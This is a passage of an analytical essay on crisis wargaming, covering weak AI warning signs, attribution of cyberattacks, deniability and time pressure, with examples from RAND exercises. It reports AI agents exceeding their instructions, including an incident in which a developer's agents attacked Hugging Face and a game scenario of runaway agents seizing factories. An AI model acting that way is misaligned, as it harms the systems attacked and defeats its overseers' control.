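An invented example shows the difference this makes to a warning. Suppose Blue thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Red is preparing an attack. Blue then sees signs of mobilisation, which appear in 90 per cent of cases where a country is preparing to attack and in 5 per cent of cases where it is not. The chance that Red is preparing an attack becomes:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

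Now suppose that Blue sees an AI sign instead, such as a sudden rush to buy chips. A government preparing to use AI against Blue would probably buy chips, but so would one that wanted its companies to sell AI services. If the sign appears in 80 per cent of hostile cases and 40 per cent of harmless ones, the result is:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33

Blue still thinks an attack is unlikely, but somewhat less so than before. The sign is weak mainly because many countries with no hostile plan also show it.

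The absence of warning signs is also evidence, and deception weakens this kind of evidence most. The middle row of the table assumes that Blue detects only 30 per cent of real mobilisations when its opponent uses a deception plan like Red's.

| Sign | Seen if Red is preparing an attack | Seen if it is not | Chance of an attack if Blue sees the sign | Chance if Blue sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
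| Mobilisation | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| Mobilisation hidden by deception | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| AI build-up | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |

If Blue saw no mobilisation and did not suspect deception, it would put the danger at 3 per cent, when the estimate should still be 16 per cent. Against a skilled deceiver, Blue would learn less from seeing no troops move than from seeing no rush to buy chips, which is a reason not to assume that armies are easier to read than AI progress.

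Blue could collect more signs of AI progress. Four independent signs of this strength would raise the chance to 80 per cent, almost as much as one clear mobilisation would. But orders for chips, a new power line and a larger building may all follow from the same decision to expand, in which case Blue would learn little more from all three than from one.

A rarer sign can be stronger evidence. For example, a developer might suddenly stop serving paying customers and give all its computing to the army. If this happens in only 30 per cent of hostile cases but in 2 per cent of harmless ones, seeing it would raise the chance that the case is hostile from 20 to 79 per cent. Analysts looking for AI indicators should therefore start with things a commercial programme would hardly ever do, even if many hostile programmes would not do them either.

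The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges the government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems (CNAS 2026). Tracking inputs is realistic, since private analysts already do much of it. Performance would be harder to track once a rival stopped publishing its best models. Neither measure would show what the rival meant to do with them.

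### What players made of Two Moonshots

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, players had to advise the president using evidence of this kind. They had heard of a Chinese AI plan with a budget of 200 billion dollars and a 12-month deadline, but the plan did not show what Chinese models could already do. They later heard that an American company claimed to have reached AGI, but the company was asking for government support at the same time, so it had a reason to exaggerate.

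Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to understand the most advanced AI at home and abroad, and to quickly assess whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across the six runs. The government could ask the American company to let experts test its model, but it had no such option with China.

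Outsiders can roughly check part of the Chinese claim. Horinger cost an estimated 6.4 billion dollars, so 200 billion would pay for about 31 similar sites, with a combined power of about 5,300 megawatts. That is five times the power of the largest data centre on Epoch AI's list, and far too much to hide. The largest sites take up to two years to build and bring into operation, so a programme with a 12-month deadline would probably depend on buildings already under construction. If satellite images showed none, players would have reason to doubt the deadline, or to suspect that Beijing was relying on better methods.

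Players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American developers. They also suggested giving the developers access to sensitive data, some of it classified. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

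Weak evidence would help explain why players who had heard the same briefing disagreed so much. In the invented example, one player might initially put the chance that Red is hostile at 10 per cent and another at 50. A mobilisation would raise their estimates to 67 and 95 per cent, so both would think an attack likely. The AI sign would raise them only to 18 and 67 per cent, and the players would go on arguing. Real players also disagreed about values, which evidence would not settle.

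If the president had followed the advice, Chinese analysts would have seen new power stations and data centres going up across the United States, and might have concluded that Washington had started a crash programme of its own. No Chinese team took part, so nobody in the exercise had to draw that conclusion or act on it.

### Who decides what the machine can do

Control in a Cold War game could look up how many divisions the Soviet Union had and how far they could travel in a day, although experts disagreed about the details. In an AI crisis game, no reference book lists how capable Red's best system really is, so Control has to decide. Control needs an answer as soon as Red orders the system to break into Blue's networks, because it has to rule on whether the attack works.

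Smith and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute what AGI means. Some definitions require a system to match people at every intellectual task, while others stress how fast it would then surpass them. Control's choice of definition would largely determine who wins, because Control might let Red's system do the work of a large staff under the first definition, but invent a new weapon within weeks under the second.

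RAND's exercises avoid the difficulty by fixing events in advance and giving AI whatever abilities the scenario needs. Players in Two Moonshots could argue about whether the company had built AGI, and the session could end without an answer. This approach would fail with a live opponent. CNAS recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's AI development. To judge whether Blue had intervened too early or too late, the organisers would have to decide what China's system could do at the time.

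Control could make the choice easier to examine by describing tasks instead of using a label such as AGI. For instance, it might rule that Red's system can do in one day what 20 good programmers do in a month, but cannot plan a military campaign. A critic could then say which assumption was wrong.

Organisers could also repeat a game while secretly varying the strength of Red's AI. Suppose nine Blue teams receive the same satellite images of Red's data centres, the same estimate of its chips and the same access to its published models. Control makes Red's best system mediocre in three games, strong in three and overwhelming in three. Because the evidence is identical, the system's true strength cannot affect Blue's first decision, but it would affect what happens next. An early attack might save Blue from an overwhelming system but start a pointless war over a mediocre one. Nine games would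 be too few to measure how often either happens, but they could reveal a policy that ends badly at all three strengths.

The game also needs a rule for what Red knows about its own capabilities. A team playing the Soviet Union knew what forces it had, but a developer may not know what a new model can do until its staff have tested it, and tests can miss things. Control could give Red test results that are sometimes wrong. Red might then threaten Blue with an ability it wrongly believes it has.

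All of these rulings would still depend on what the umpires expect from AI. Umpires who expect slow progress will reject Red's boldest claims as implausible, while those who expect a sudden leap will accept them. If the after-action report states the level Control chose and why, readers who expect something different can at least judge how much of the outcome to discount.

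## Who did it: open moves and deniable acts

A satellite image can show that a data centre has burned down without showing who set the fire. A government that wants to retaliate needs attribution, which means working out who carried out an act and convincing others. War on the Rocks describes how hard it is to identify a cyberattacker quickly and confidently enough to support a threat or a reprisal. Even a government that knows who was responsible may be unable to prove its case in public. Sukin and Hedgecock explain in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026) that publishing the evidence can reveal an unrepaired weakness or the methods the victim uses to detect intruders.

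A threat to retaliate deters a rival only if the rival expects punishment for attacking and none for holding back. Suppose a rival would gain 40 units from a secret attack, and retaliation would cost it 100. It expects the victim to trace the attack and retaliate 70 per cent of the time, so the expected punishment is 70 and the attack doesn't pay. But suppose somebody else will attack if the rival does not, and the victim would blame the rival for that attack half the time. Attacking then adds only 20 units to the punishment the rival should expect:

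(0.7 − 0.5) × 100 = 20

The rival would gain 40, so it attacks. A government that blames the usual suspect without good evidence therefore risks punishing an innocent country and also weakens its own deterrent.

### Open and hidden moves in the Cold War games

Most of the moves that drove the crises in the Cold War games were open, so players rarely had to ask who had made them. When Soviet troops took over Berlin or American aircraft mined the harbour at Haiphong, everyone knew whose forces had done it. RAND's 1956 rules did, however, let a team hide a move.

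The SIGMA games came closer to the problem of deniable acts because both sides in Vietnam fought partly through others. The United States could deny involvement in the covert raids of 1964 because South Vietnamese forces were to carry them out, but the capture of an American airman at the start of SIGMA I-64 made that kind of denial harder.

Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish uncertainty from deniability, which people often confuse. Uncertainty means that the victim doubts who attacked, while deniability means that the attacker has arranged matters so that it can deny involvement, even if the victim is sure. Israel, for example, stayed silent for more than a decade about its 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear facility. The raids on North Vietnam were deniable in this sense, but Hanoi had little doubt about who had planned them.

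In Proud Prophet, NATO reportedly needed four days to find the source of the biological attack on Bonn. It then took up defensive positions along the whole West German border, according to War Room. Red's armies attacked soon afterwards, which would have identified Red as responsible even if NATO's investigators had failed, so secrecy gained Red a few days at most. NATO would have faced a harder decision if Red had released the agent and stopped there, because any reprisal would have rested on the investigators' evidence alone.

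### Cyberattacks in later games

More recent games have dealt with cyberattacks, which are easier to disown than an invasion. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 officials and experts. Blue suffered large cyberattacks in all six, some with effects in allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons. No Blue team retaliated for these attacks. The organisers had told players who was responsible, so doubt about the attacker's identity cannot explain their restraint. One player said, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically".

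Players were just as cautious about using cyber weapons themselves. In five of the six games, they launched cyberattacks only after they had begun destructive conventional attacks, and they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to attack a network. Some feared that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war". In the sixth game, a risk-taking Blue leader opened with cyberattacks and followed them with a large conventional offensive.

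Schneider suggests that the United States may feel strong enough to absorb a cyberattack, or that an attack through a computer does not provoke the same gut reaction as a bomb. If American restraint comes from strength, a weaker state might respond much more violently to the same attack.

Hoover's *International Crisis War Game* introduced the largest experiment. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports results from 580 players in 115 teams at eleven locations. More than half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 71 per cent were American. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which faced "Other State", an equally strong nuclear power. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

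The organisers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear missiles for a time. They told some teams, including some that had the weapon, that Other State had a similar weapon against them. The remaining teams faced neither condition. The instructions described the weapon as fairly covert, though investigators might eventually trace it.

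| What the organisers told the team | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has a cyber weapon | 28% | – | 0% |
| Only Other State has one | 28% | – | 0% |
| Only your side has one | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both sides have one | 38% | 92% | 11% |

Vulnerable teams became more careful, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Many scholars had expected teams afraid of losing control of their missiles to fire them early. Teams confident that they could disarm the enemy escalated most. The organisers had described the cyber weapon and the weakness in almost the same uncertain language, but players trusted the weapon more than they feared the weakness. About 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans for the second scenario.

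Only 9 per cent of all teams, about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in that scenario, so the differences in the last column rest on a handful of decisions. The finding about cyber weapons is firmer because many teams used them.

Many players chose the cyber weapon because they considered it less escalatory, and some expected the victim to have trouble tracing it. This was poor reasoning in their scenario, because Other State had one obvious enemy and was unlikely to wait for an investigation if its missile controls failed during a war. The game had no opposing team, and nobody ruled on the results, so players never found out how Other State would have reacted.

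Cyberattacks were also often just one part of a larger plan. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote that they intended to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with other kinds of attack, and four planned other attacks without it.

One team that was itself vulnerable gave junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command network. It planned to tell Other State, presumably as a deterrent. But this meant deciding who was responsible before an attack happened. If criminals or a third country broke into the network, the commanders might fire at Other State for something it had not done.

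The players at the Naval War College thought cyberattacks were too dangerous to use, while many in the later experiment thought they were the safer choice. The design may explain some of this difference, because the organisers gave the later teams a ready-made weapon and described it as powerful. In both cases, however, players did not treat a cyberattack as equivalent to a physical one, a point Schneider also made to The Record.

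Cyber operations seem to have little effect on how violent a crisis becomes overall. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer found this in *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (2022), which analysed a game series with more than 500 players. Before war broke out, players mostly used cyber operations to shape public opinion in support of diplomacy, and afterwards to support their armed forces. This is compatible with the nuclear results, since an attack on a rival's missile controls is far more dangerous than a social media campaign.

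*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports similar results from a survey of 800 people recruited online. In a cyber crisis, 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred an escalatory attack. In related games, players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

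None of these results shows what players do when they don't know who attacked. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri come closer in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, which describes games they ran for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, about destructive cyberattacks on the United States. According to the text posted on The Republic of Agora (2025), uncertainty about the attacker kept players from retaliating quickly in the scenarios about China and Russia. One player wanted to punish the attacker but said "we are not sure who to impose costs against". Another described having to "hurry up and wait", because the government needed to stall for time while taking forceful action.

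### Whether deniability prevents wars

According to a review in Lawfare, the political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* that deniability lets both sides back away. He thinks secrecy protects leaders from hawks at home, who might force them to answer an open provocation. It also shows the other side that the intervening state cares about its aims but wants to keep the conflict limited. The victim can pretend not to know who attacked, as long as the attacker doesn't boast about it.

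Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, argues that policymakers should not count on this. He describes two ways a limited cyberattack can go wrong. The victim may consider the attack severe even though the attacker considered it mild, because the two governments have no shared understanding of which cyberattacks are acceptable in a crisis. Or the attack may do more damage than intended, for example by spreading from a local power grid to a much larger one. In ordinary times the victim might accept that the extra damage was an accident, but in a crisis it is more likely to suspect that it was deliberate.

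Fischerkeller also points out that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear powers of similar strength. Rivals have disrupted each other's networks for years without going to war, but neither side expected an invasion at the time. He is right that one can infer little about a crisis from this record. The same lack of experience makes his fears hard to confirm, and most players in the games above were more restrained than one would expect from his argument.

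Sukin and Hedgecock offer a way to combine the two views. They surveyed American military cadets (735, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Research on gray-zone conflicts*) about attacks that used cyber operations or proxies, armed groups acting for a state. The cadets were more likely to want to escalate after a deniable attack than after an open one, but they wanted a less intense response. Sukin and Hedgecock explain this with an escalation ladder like Kahn's. Deniable attacks start on a low rung, where climbing one step carries little risk, while the victim of an open attack is already high up and has more to fear from the next step.

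An invented example shows what this could mean for the risk of war. Suppose war begins on the seventh rung of a ladder. An open attack starts on the sixth, and the chance that the victim climbs to the seventh is 30 per cent. A deniable attack starts on the second, and each side in turn has a 60 per cent chance of climbing one rung. The chance of five such steps in a row is:

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

So a single deniable attack is much less likely to lead to war than an open one, even though retaliation is twice as likely. But governments may attack more often when they expect to get away with it. If a government carries out four deniable attacks where it would have risked only one open attack, the chance that at least one of the four leads to war is:

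1 − (1 − 0.08)⁴ ≈ 0.28

That is almost as dangerous as the open attack. Carson's argument can therefore be correct about each attack and still be a poor guide to policy if deniability makes governments much less careful. We can't tell from the cadets' answers whether it does, because the survey measured how a victim would respond, not how often an attacker would try.

### Los Angeles, before and after attribution

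RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had players respond first to an unknown attacker and then to a known one. In the first turn, American intelligence cannot identify who is behind a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Fifty people took part across the four runs, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest analysts.

In every run, players tried to work out who the attacker was, because they wanted very different responses to different suspects. Smith and colleagues describe three of them:

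| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | What they would want from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since China is the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
| A runaway AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Rapid, close cooperation |

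Players recognised that they could not mobilise against China and seek its help at the same time. Even a cautious mix of the two would probably fail, because Beijing would have little reason to open its networks to a government that was moving warships towards Taiwan.

The players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would be useful no matter who had attacked. These included better protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But they said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

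A simple calculation shows why fear of another attack lowers the standard of proof. Suppose retaliating against the right country is worth 20 units, and retaliating against the wrong one costs 100. If waiting costs nothing, the government should be at least 83 per cent sure before it retaliates. If waiting costs 30 because more attacks may follow, the required level falls:

(100 − 30) ÷ (100 + 20) ≈ 0.58

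A country that is 60 per cent likely to be guilty is safe in the first case but not in the second, although the evidence is the same. No-regret measures make waiting less dangerous. If they cut the harm from waiting from 30 to 5, the government again needs to be 79 per cent sure, and its investigators have more time.

In the second turn, players learned that runaway AI agents were responsible and had begun to take over factories. Discussion then moved away from punishing a state. Players in all four runs wanted international cooperation, including with China, and a private channel to Beijing that both governments had set up before the crisis. They wanted ways to attack the agents, from isolating one data centre to disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to know what the agents were trying to achieve and whether anyone could communicate with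 them.

States still mattered, and players asked for ways to discourage other governments from exploiting the emergency. They also wanted to find out who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. Learning that an AI had carried out the attack therefore only partly settled who was responsible. If a Chinese laboratory had lost control of the agents, Washington would need China's help and would also have a serious grievance against it.

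RAND writes the second turn in advance, so a group that had advised mobilising against China did not have to explain itself to a Chinese team a week later and then ask for help. The briefing also gave players a clear and correct answer, after seven days, about who was behind the attack. A real government might receive only a likely answer, with some of its agencies still convinced that it was China.

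### Acts that no government ordered

Someone ordered the raids on North Vietnam and, in the game, the attack on Bonn. An AI agent can do serious damage abroad without anyone ordering it, and its developer may not know about it at first.

This has already happened on a smaller scale than in RAND's scenario. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and the company traced the attack to them on 20 July. In another case that year, SBS News reported in September that an intrusion into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place on 18 June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September.

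| Case | Delay | What happened at the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonn, in Proud Prophet | Four days of game time | NATO found the source |
| Los Angeles, in Robot Insurgency | About a week of game time | Players learned that AI agents were responsible |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Nine days from the start of the attack | OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | 84 days | The government learned of the intrusion |

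The delays measure different things, so the table cannot show that real attribution is slower than attribution in games. But it suggests that a week is a reasonable assumption for an exercise and that organisers should also try much longer delays. OpenAI also had an advantage in its investigation, because a developer can examine its own agents' records. A foreign government would have to ask for those records or steal them.

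If the July attack had hit a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might have asked Washington on the second day whether it was responsible. American officials had not ordered the attack, so they could have denied it in good faith. A week later, they would have had to admit that an American company's agents were behind it. To Beijing, this would look much like a lie that Washington admitted only when the evidence came out. An honest government should therefore be slow to deny an attack and could instead promise to question its AI companies, although that answer might sound evasive.

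Real accidents also make false excuses more believable. Sukin and Hedgecock describe how a state that sponsors an armed group can claim that the group disobeyed it. A government that used AI agents for a deliberate attack could make the same claim about them and cite the Hugging Face case as a precedent. The more often agents exceed their instructions, the less a victim can infer about a government's intent from tracing an attack to that country's systems.

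One response is to hold governments responsible for whatever AI agents from their territory do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush took a similar position on states that harboured terrorists. Holding governments responsible would give a victim somebody to threaten and give governments a stronger reason to supervise their companies. But a government that expects the same punishment for an accident as for an attack has good reason to hide the accident, which would deprive the victim of the technical help it needs most. A victim could instead demand help and compensation for a promptly reported accident, and keep retaliation for governments that conceal one. The victim would still need to be able to tell that a government had known.

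A crisis game could test how players respond when they don't know whether their own side caused the damage. In the Cold War games, the Red team always knew what it had ordered. In an AI crisis game, Control could privately tell Red that a company in Red's country has lost track of some of its AI agents, without saying whether those agents caused the damage in Blue's networks. Blue would then ask Red if it was responsible, and Red would have to answer before it knew.

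## Time pressure, surprise and the quality of decisions

A government accused of a cyberattack it did not order may have to reply before its own investigators know what happened. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, the Princeton political scientist Charles Hermann (1969) defines a crisis as a situation that threatens goals leaders rank highly, leaves them little time to respond before it changes, and takes them by surprise.

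Hermann defines decision time as the time leaders have before events change the choice they face. In 1962, President Kennedy had about a week to decide what to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba, because they would be much harder to remove once they were ready to fire. In 1950, President Truman took five days from his first meeting on the invasion of South Korea to commit ground troops. The Soviet ultimatum on Berlin in 1961 was also very threatening, but it gave the West six months and repeated a demand from 1958, so it does not meet Hermann's definition of a crisis.

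*The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) uses a later definition of crisis that keeps threat and urgency but replaces the third condition, surprise, with uncertainty. This suits AI better because people have predicted many kinds of AI emergency, so one might not surprise officials even if they had no idea what was going on.

### What stress does to decisions

Shapiro and Gilbert (1975), in *Crisis Management*, reviewed more than 100 studies for the US Defense Department. They concluded that people who feel short of time consider fewer options, decide before they have to and choose wrongly more often. Their standard for a well-supported finding was undemanding, requiring only that at least two sound studies agree and that the finding seem to apply to real decisions.

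The effect of threat depends on its strength. *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George 1986) describes an inverted U, in which moderate stress improves performance but, beyond some point, people pay attention to less, think more rigidly and look less far ahead. Their perceptions also become distorted, so they may misread an opponent. Nobody can say in advance where that point lies for a particular leader. People can recover if they have time. When Truman heard that China had entered the Korean War, he first blamed his Republican opponents, then settled down to deal with it. But a leader with only an hour to respond might act on that first reaction.

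Surprise matters because it usually means that nobody has prepared a plan. Hermann hypothesized that surprised leaders would rely on loose analogies with earlier crises and on whether they already considered the other side hostile. He expected leaders who had seen the crisis coming to use an existing plan and change little of it. Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton later examined 81 cases in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers* (2014) and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they made decisions.

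Haste may also make people more aggressive. In *Shooting From the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025) asked 1,253 American adults to imagine leading the United States against a country that was threatening to invade its neighbour. One group had to choose quickly between diplomacy and air strikes, and took seven seconds on average. The other had to think for at least 30 seconds before choosing. In the hurried group, 28 per cent favoured air strikes, compared with 21 per cent in the other group.

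The experiment is only a rough guide to crises. The slower group was also told to weigh the advantages and disadvantages, which may have mattered as much as the extra time. The imaginary enemy had no nuclear weapons and half the military strength of the American forces nearby, so an attack looked fairly safe. A president with an hour and a room of advisers is also in a very different position from someone answering a survey in seven seconds.

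### Three games with three timetables

RAND tried three ways of organising a crisis game in the early 1960s, each with a different timetable. Averch and Lavin (1964) describe the results in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*. All three games imagined a confrontation in Europe between 1966 and 1969, in which the United States was locally weaker than the Soviet Union but each was vulnerable to the other. Three or four organisers spent two to four weeks on each game, and five to twelve other people played.

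| | North Flank | Central Front | South Flank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing time | Two afternoons | Five consecutive mornings | Two weeks, with Blue and Red meeting on alternate mornings |
| How Blue decided | Five people with a captain in name only | A captain responsible for a single decision, usually after a vote | Separate political and military sections, with the political section in charge |
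| What the teams learned of each other | Both revealed their plans in a joint seminar | Messages screened by Control | Messages screened by Control |
| Main weakness | No agreed plans and no real diplomacy | Little time for research or consultation | Poor communication between Blue's two sections |

In the North Flank game, each team had about an hour to prepare its plans. That was too little time for five people to talk through their differences, and the captains were reluctant to impose a decision. The teams then heard each other's plans, which real governments would have kept secret, and this affected what they planned next.

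The Central Front game gave captains more authority and the teams more time. Each team wrote plans for the next period, and Control worked out how the two sets of plans would interact before moving the clock forward. Players objected when the clock moved more than a little, because a real government would revise its plans as news came in. They also concentrated too narrowly on the immediate confrontation, and slow measures seemed pointless in a game that would end on Friday.

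In the South Flank game, the teams met on alternate days, so each could study the other's move and consult outsiders before replying. The organisers also divided Blue between a president and secretary of state on one side and a secretary of defense and chief of staff on the other. Averch and Lavin liked this version best, though they thought Red should have had internal roles too.

The teams in these games had few ways to communicate. Blue and Red could exchange formal notes and hotline messages, but their ambassadors could not talk privately, and neither side could send a deniable informal agent. As a result, a note alone tended to look weak and a military move alone could mean almost anything, so teams usually combined the two. They avoided specific ultimatums, which would have committed the prestige of both sides, and instead warned vaguely of general war.

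Control also played the smaller countries while knowing both teams' plans. It could find only two reasonable ways to play an important one, as silent or as wavering. In the South Flank game, Blue heard that one such country had not answered its note, while Red heard that the country's loyalty was in doubt. Blue drew conclusions from the silence and acted on them. Red told Control it was willing to accept Blue's terms, but Control then changed the country's behaviour to keep the game going. Anyone who looked only at how long the crisis lasted would miss Red's willingness to settle, which is important evidence.

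Violence grew in a similar way in all three games. Red had changed the situation by force or pressure, and Blue refused to negotiate until Red undid the change. Some Blue players wanted to escalate by the smallest possible steps, to test Red's intentions and leave it room to back down. Others replied that Red could predict and match small steps, especially where it was stronger, so Blue needed large jumps whose risks Red could not calculate.

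Blue compromised by starting with small steps and switching to large ones if those failed. Red matched Blue's moves, and after a few exchanges Blue decided that further small steps were useless. Averch and Lavin thought this often produced too little pressure at low levels of violence and too much at high ones. Red, which would have settled for minor political gains, took risks out of proportion to them. Blue also tried to look irrational enough to carry out a reckless threat, but such moves tended to look like bluffs.

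Time pressure contributed to this. Teams that waited often lost options they wanted to keep, and they had little chance to find out what a note meant. Matching the other side's last move was also convenient for people in a hurry because it requires no forecast of the next one. Averch and Lavin expected a real crisis to escalate more slowly because governments have more diplomatic options at each level, but they were less sure that a real crisis in Europe would stop at a lower level. As in the SIGMA series, some people played more than once, so the games were not independent tests.

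### Decisions that did not become actions

In *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1965) also used hand-played games to study what happens after leaders decide. They found that political decisions and military actions did not match. The political and military sections had different responsibilities, saw the crisis differently and worked in different ways. Political leaders also often adapted their policies poorly when the limits of the command system became clear.

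Some of this may have come from the games' design. In the South Flank game, Blue's military section learned about Red only through Control and its own political colleagues, while the political section could not get military facts quickly. But real governments could plausibly have the same problem. If a president orders a six-hour halt to air strikes and tells the enemy about it, but the order takes three hours to reach every base, the enemy will see three hours of bombing during the promised halt.

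An AI crisis could also involve people outside the chain of command. A president might order a company to disconnect a data centre that runaway AI agents are using. The company might leave a few machines running because a hospital depends on them, and the president, unaware of this, would then tell Beijing that the site was offline. RAND's AI exercises end with a recommendation, so players never have to deal with an order that somebody carries out badly.

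### How games distort time

A game changes how long things take and how decision-makers feel. The directions in the last column are judgements, because nobody has measured most of these effects separately.

| Distortion | What it does | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed clock | One decision covers days or weeks | More escalation, because a team cannot stop halfway |
| Pauses between moves | Events wait while players talk | More caution and better-argued decisions |
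| No fatigue | Players stay fresh and sleep normally | Better judgement, especially late in the crisis |
| No staffs | Players have fewer facts and options, but nobody delays or weakens their orders | Faster and bolder decisions |
| No real surprise | Players arrive expecting a crisis | A calmer and quicker first response |

The compressed clock is easy to misunderstand because it does not necessarily rush each decision. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, a week of game time separates the two discussions. Each lasts about as long as a real meeting might, but a real committee that met twice a day would have 14 meetings in that week. Suppose each meeting has a 20 per cent chance of catching a particular mistake, independently of the others. The chance of catching it is:

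1 − 0.8² = 0.36 with two meetings

1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.96 with 14

In real meetings, the same people tend to miss the same things each time, so the meetings are not independent and the true gap is smaller. Even so, an exercise with two turns will make officials look more committed to their first idea than they would be in practice.

The effect of leaving staffs out of a game depends on the government being played. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro, 2025) discusses a book by the political scientist Tyler Jost that traces miscalculation in crises partly to how governments organise their national security bureaucracies. Players without a staff miss the warnings a good one would have given them, but may also be spared the mistakes of a bad one. These distortions push in different directions, so nobody can correct a game's result simply by assuming that real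 leaders would be more cautious, or less.

### Fast and slow AI crises

In a fast AI crisis, a system acts, or a new capability comes into use, within hours. In a slow one, officials learn of an event weeks after it happened. The two can turn into each other, because the time left for a decision is the time until the situation changes minus the time officials take to notice. Suppose a rival steals an AI model and needs 60 days to put it to use:

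| Victim discovers the theft after | Time left to prevent its use |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 50 days |
| 57 days | 3 days |
| 70 days | None |

If the event is discovered on day 57, the government faces a crisis in Hermann's sense, even though the event is almost two months old. If it is discovered on day 70, that deadline no longer applies, and the government may have months to decide how to respond. An event can also happen too fast to stop but come to light only later. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face a week after it had ended.

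The research on stress applies most directly to a fast crisis, in which officials would probably consider few options and judge the rival by their existing view of it. A small group at the top would make the decision and skip the usual procedures.

A slow crisis gives decision-makers time to search for a better option, though they may not use it well. Hermann gives two examples of surprising threats that left time to think. In February 1947, Britain told Washington that it could no longer support Greece, and fifteen weeks of American work led to the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. In July 1956, Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain and France attacked after three months of diplomacy and military planning. American pressure soon forced them to withdraw.

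Officials may also fail to recognize a slow crisis. Hermann expected that when a surprise seems harmless and has no deadline, offices would pass the matter around, none would consider it their job, and nobody would decide anything. He called this inertia. It could easily happen with an old report that an AI agent entered a government website, even if the agent were still active elsewhere.

Mandel's *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises* assesses political games as a way to cope with distorted decision-making in crises. If practice helps, it probably helps most with the kind of crisis people have practised. A two-hour exercise mainly prepares them for the first meeting of a fast crisis. Even that meeting is easier in the exercise than in a real crisis, because the facilitator brings a list of options and nothing happens while they talk. The exercise hardly prepares them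 for a slow crisis, because they already know from the invitation that the matter deserves their time, whereas in a real one they would have to recognise this themselves.

Practising for a slow crisis would need a different format. The same officials could meet for half an hour a week over two months, with an AI incident as one of ten agenda items, and receive a little more evidence about it each time. Organisers would record when somebody first asked for a decision. For a fast crisis, they could keep the game clock running while the officials talked and interrupt them with news every ten minutes.

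### When advance plans help

Plans should help most in a fast crisis, because people can think about the options beforehand. The Berlin blockade of 1948 is an encouraging example. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, had proposed an airlift in early April in case the Soviets cut off the roads and railways. When they began to do so on 24 June, he called for a temporary airlift to start the next day. Truman and his advisers took another month to decide to continue and expand it.

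The American response to the loss of a U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in May 1960 went badly. Officials had prepared a cover story about a research flight that had strayed off course, assuming that the Soviets could not produce much evidence. Officials repeated the story even after Moscow announced that it had shot down a spy plane, and the Soviets then produced the pilot.

Clay's plan gained time and committed the United States to little, since Truman could have stopped the flights. The cover story depended on one assumption, and officials had no good way to retreat when that assumption proved wrong. NATO's doctrine in Proud Prophet was worse in both respects, because it relied on a guess about how the Soviets would respond and its later stages could not be reversed.

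Governments preparing for an AI crisis could use this difference to decide which steps to authorise in advance. Suppose that disconnecting a data centre prevents 50 units of harm if an attack is real and costs 2 if it is a false alarm. Disconnecting is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above:

2 ÷ (50 + 2) ≈ 4 per cent

Suppose a strike on the rival would prevent the same harm but cost 100 if the alarm were false. The required chance is then:

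100 ÷ (50 + 100) ≈ 67 per cent

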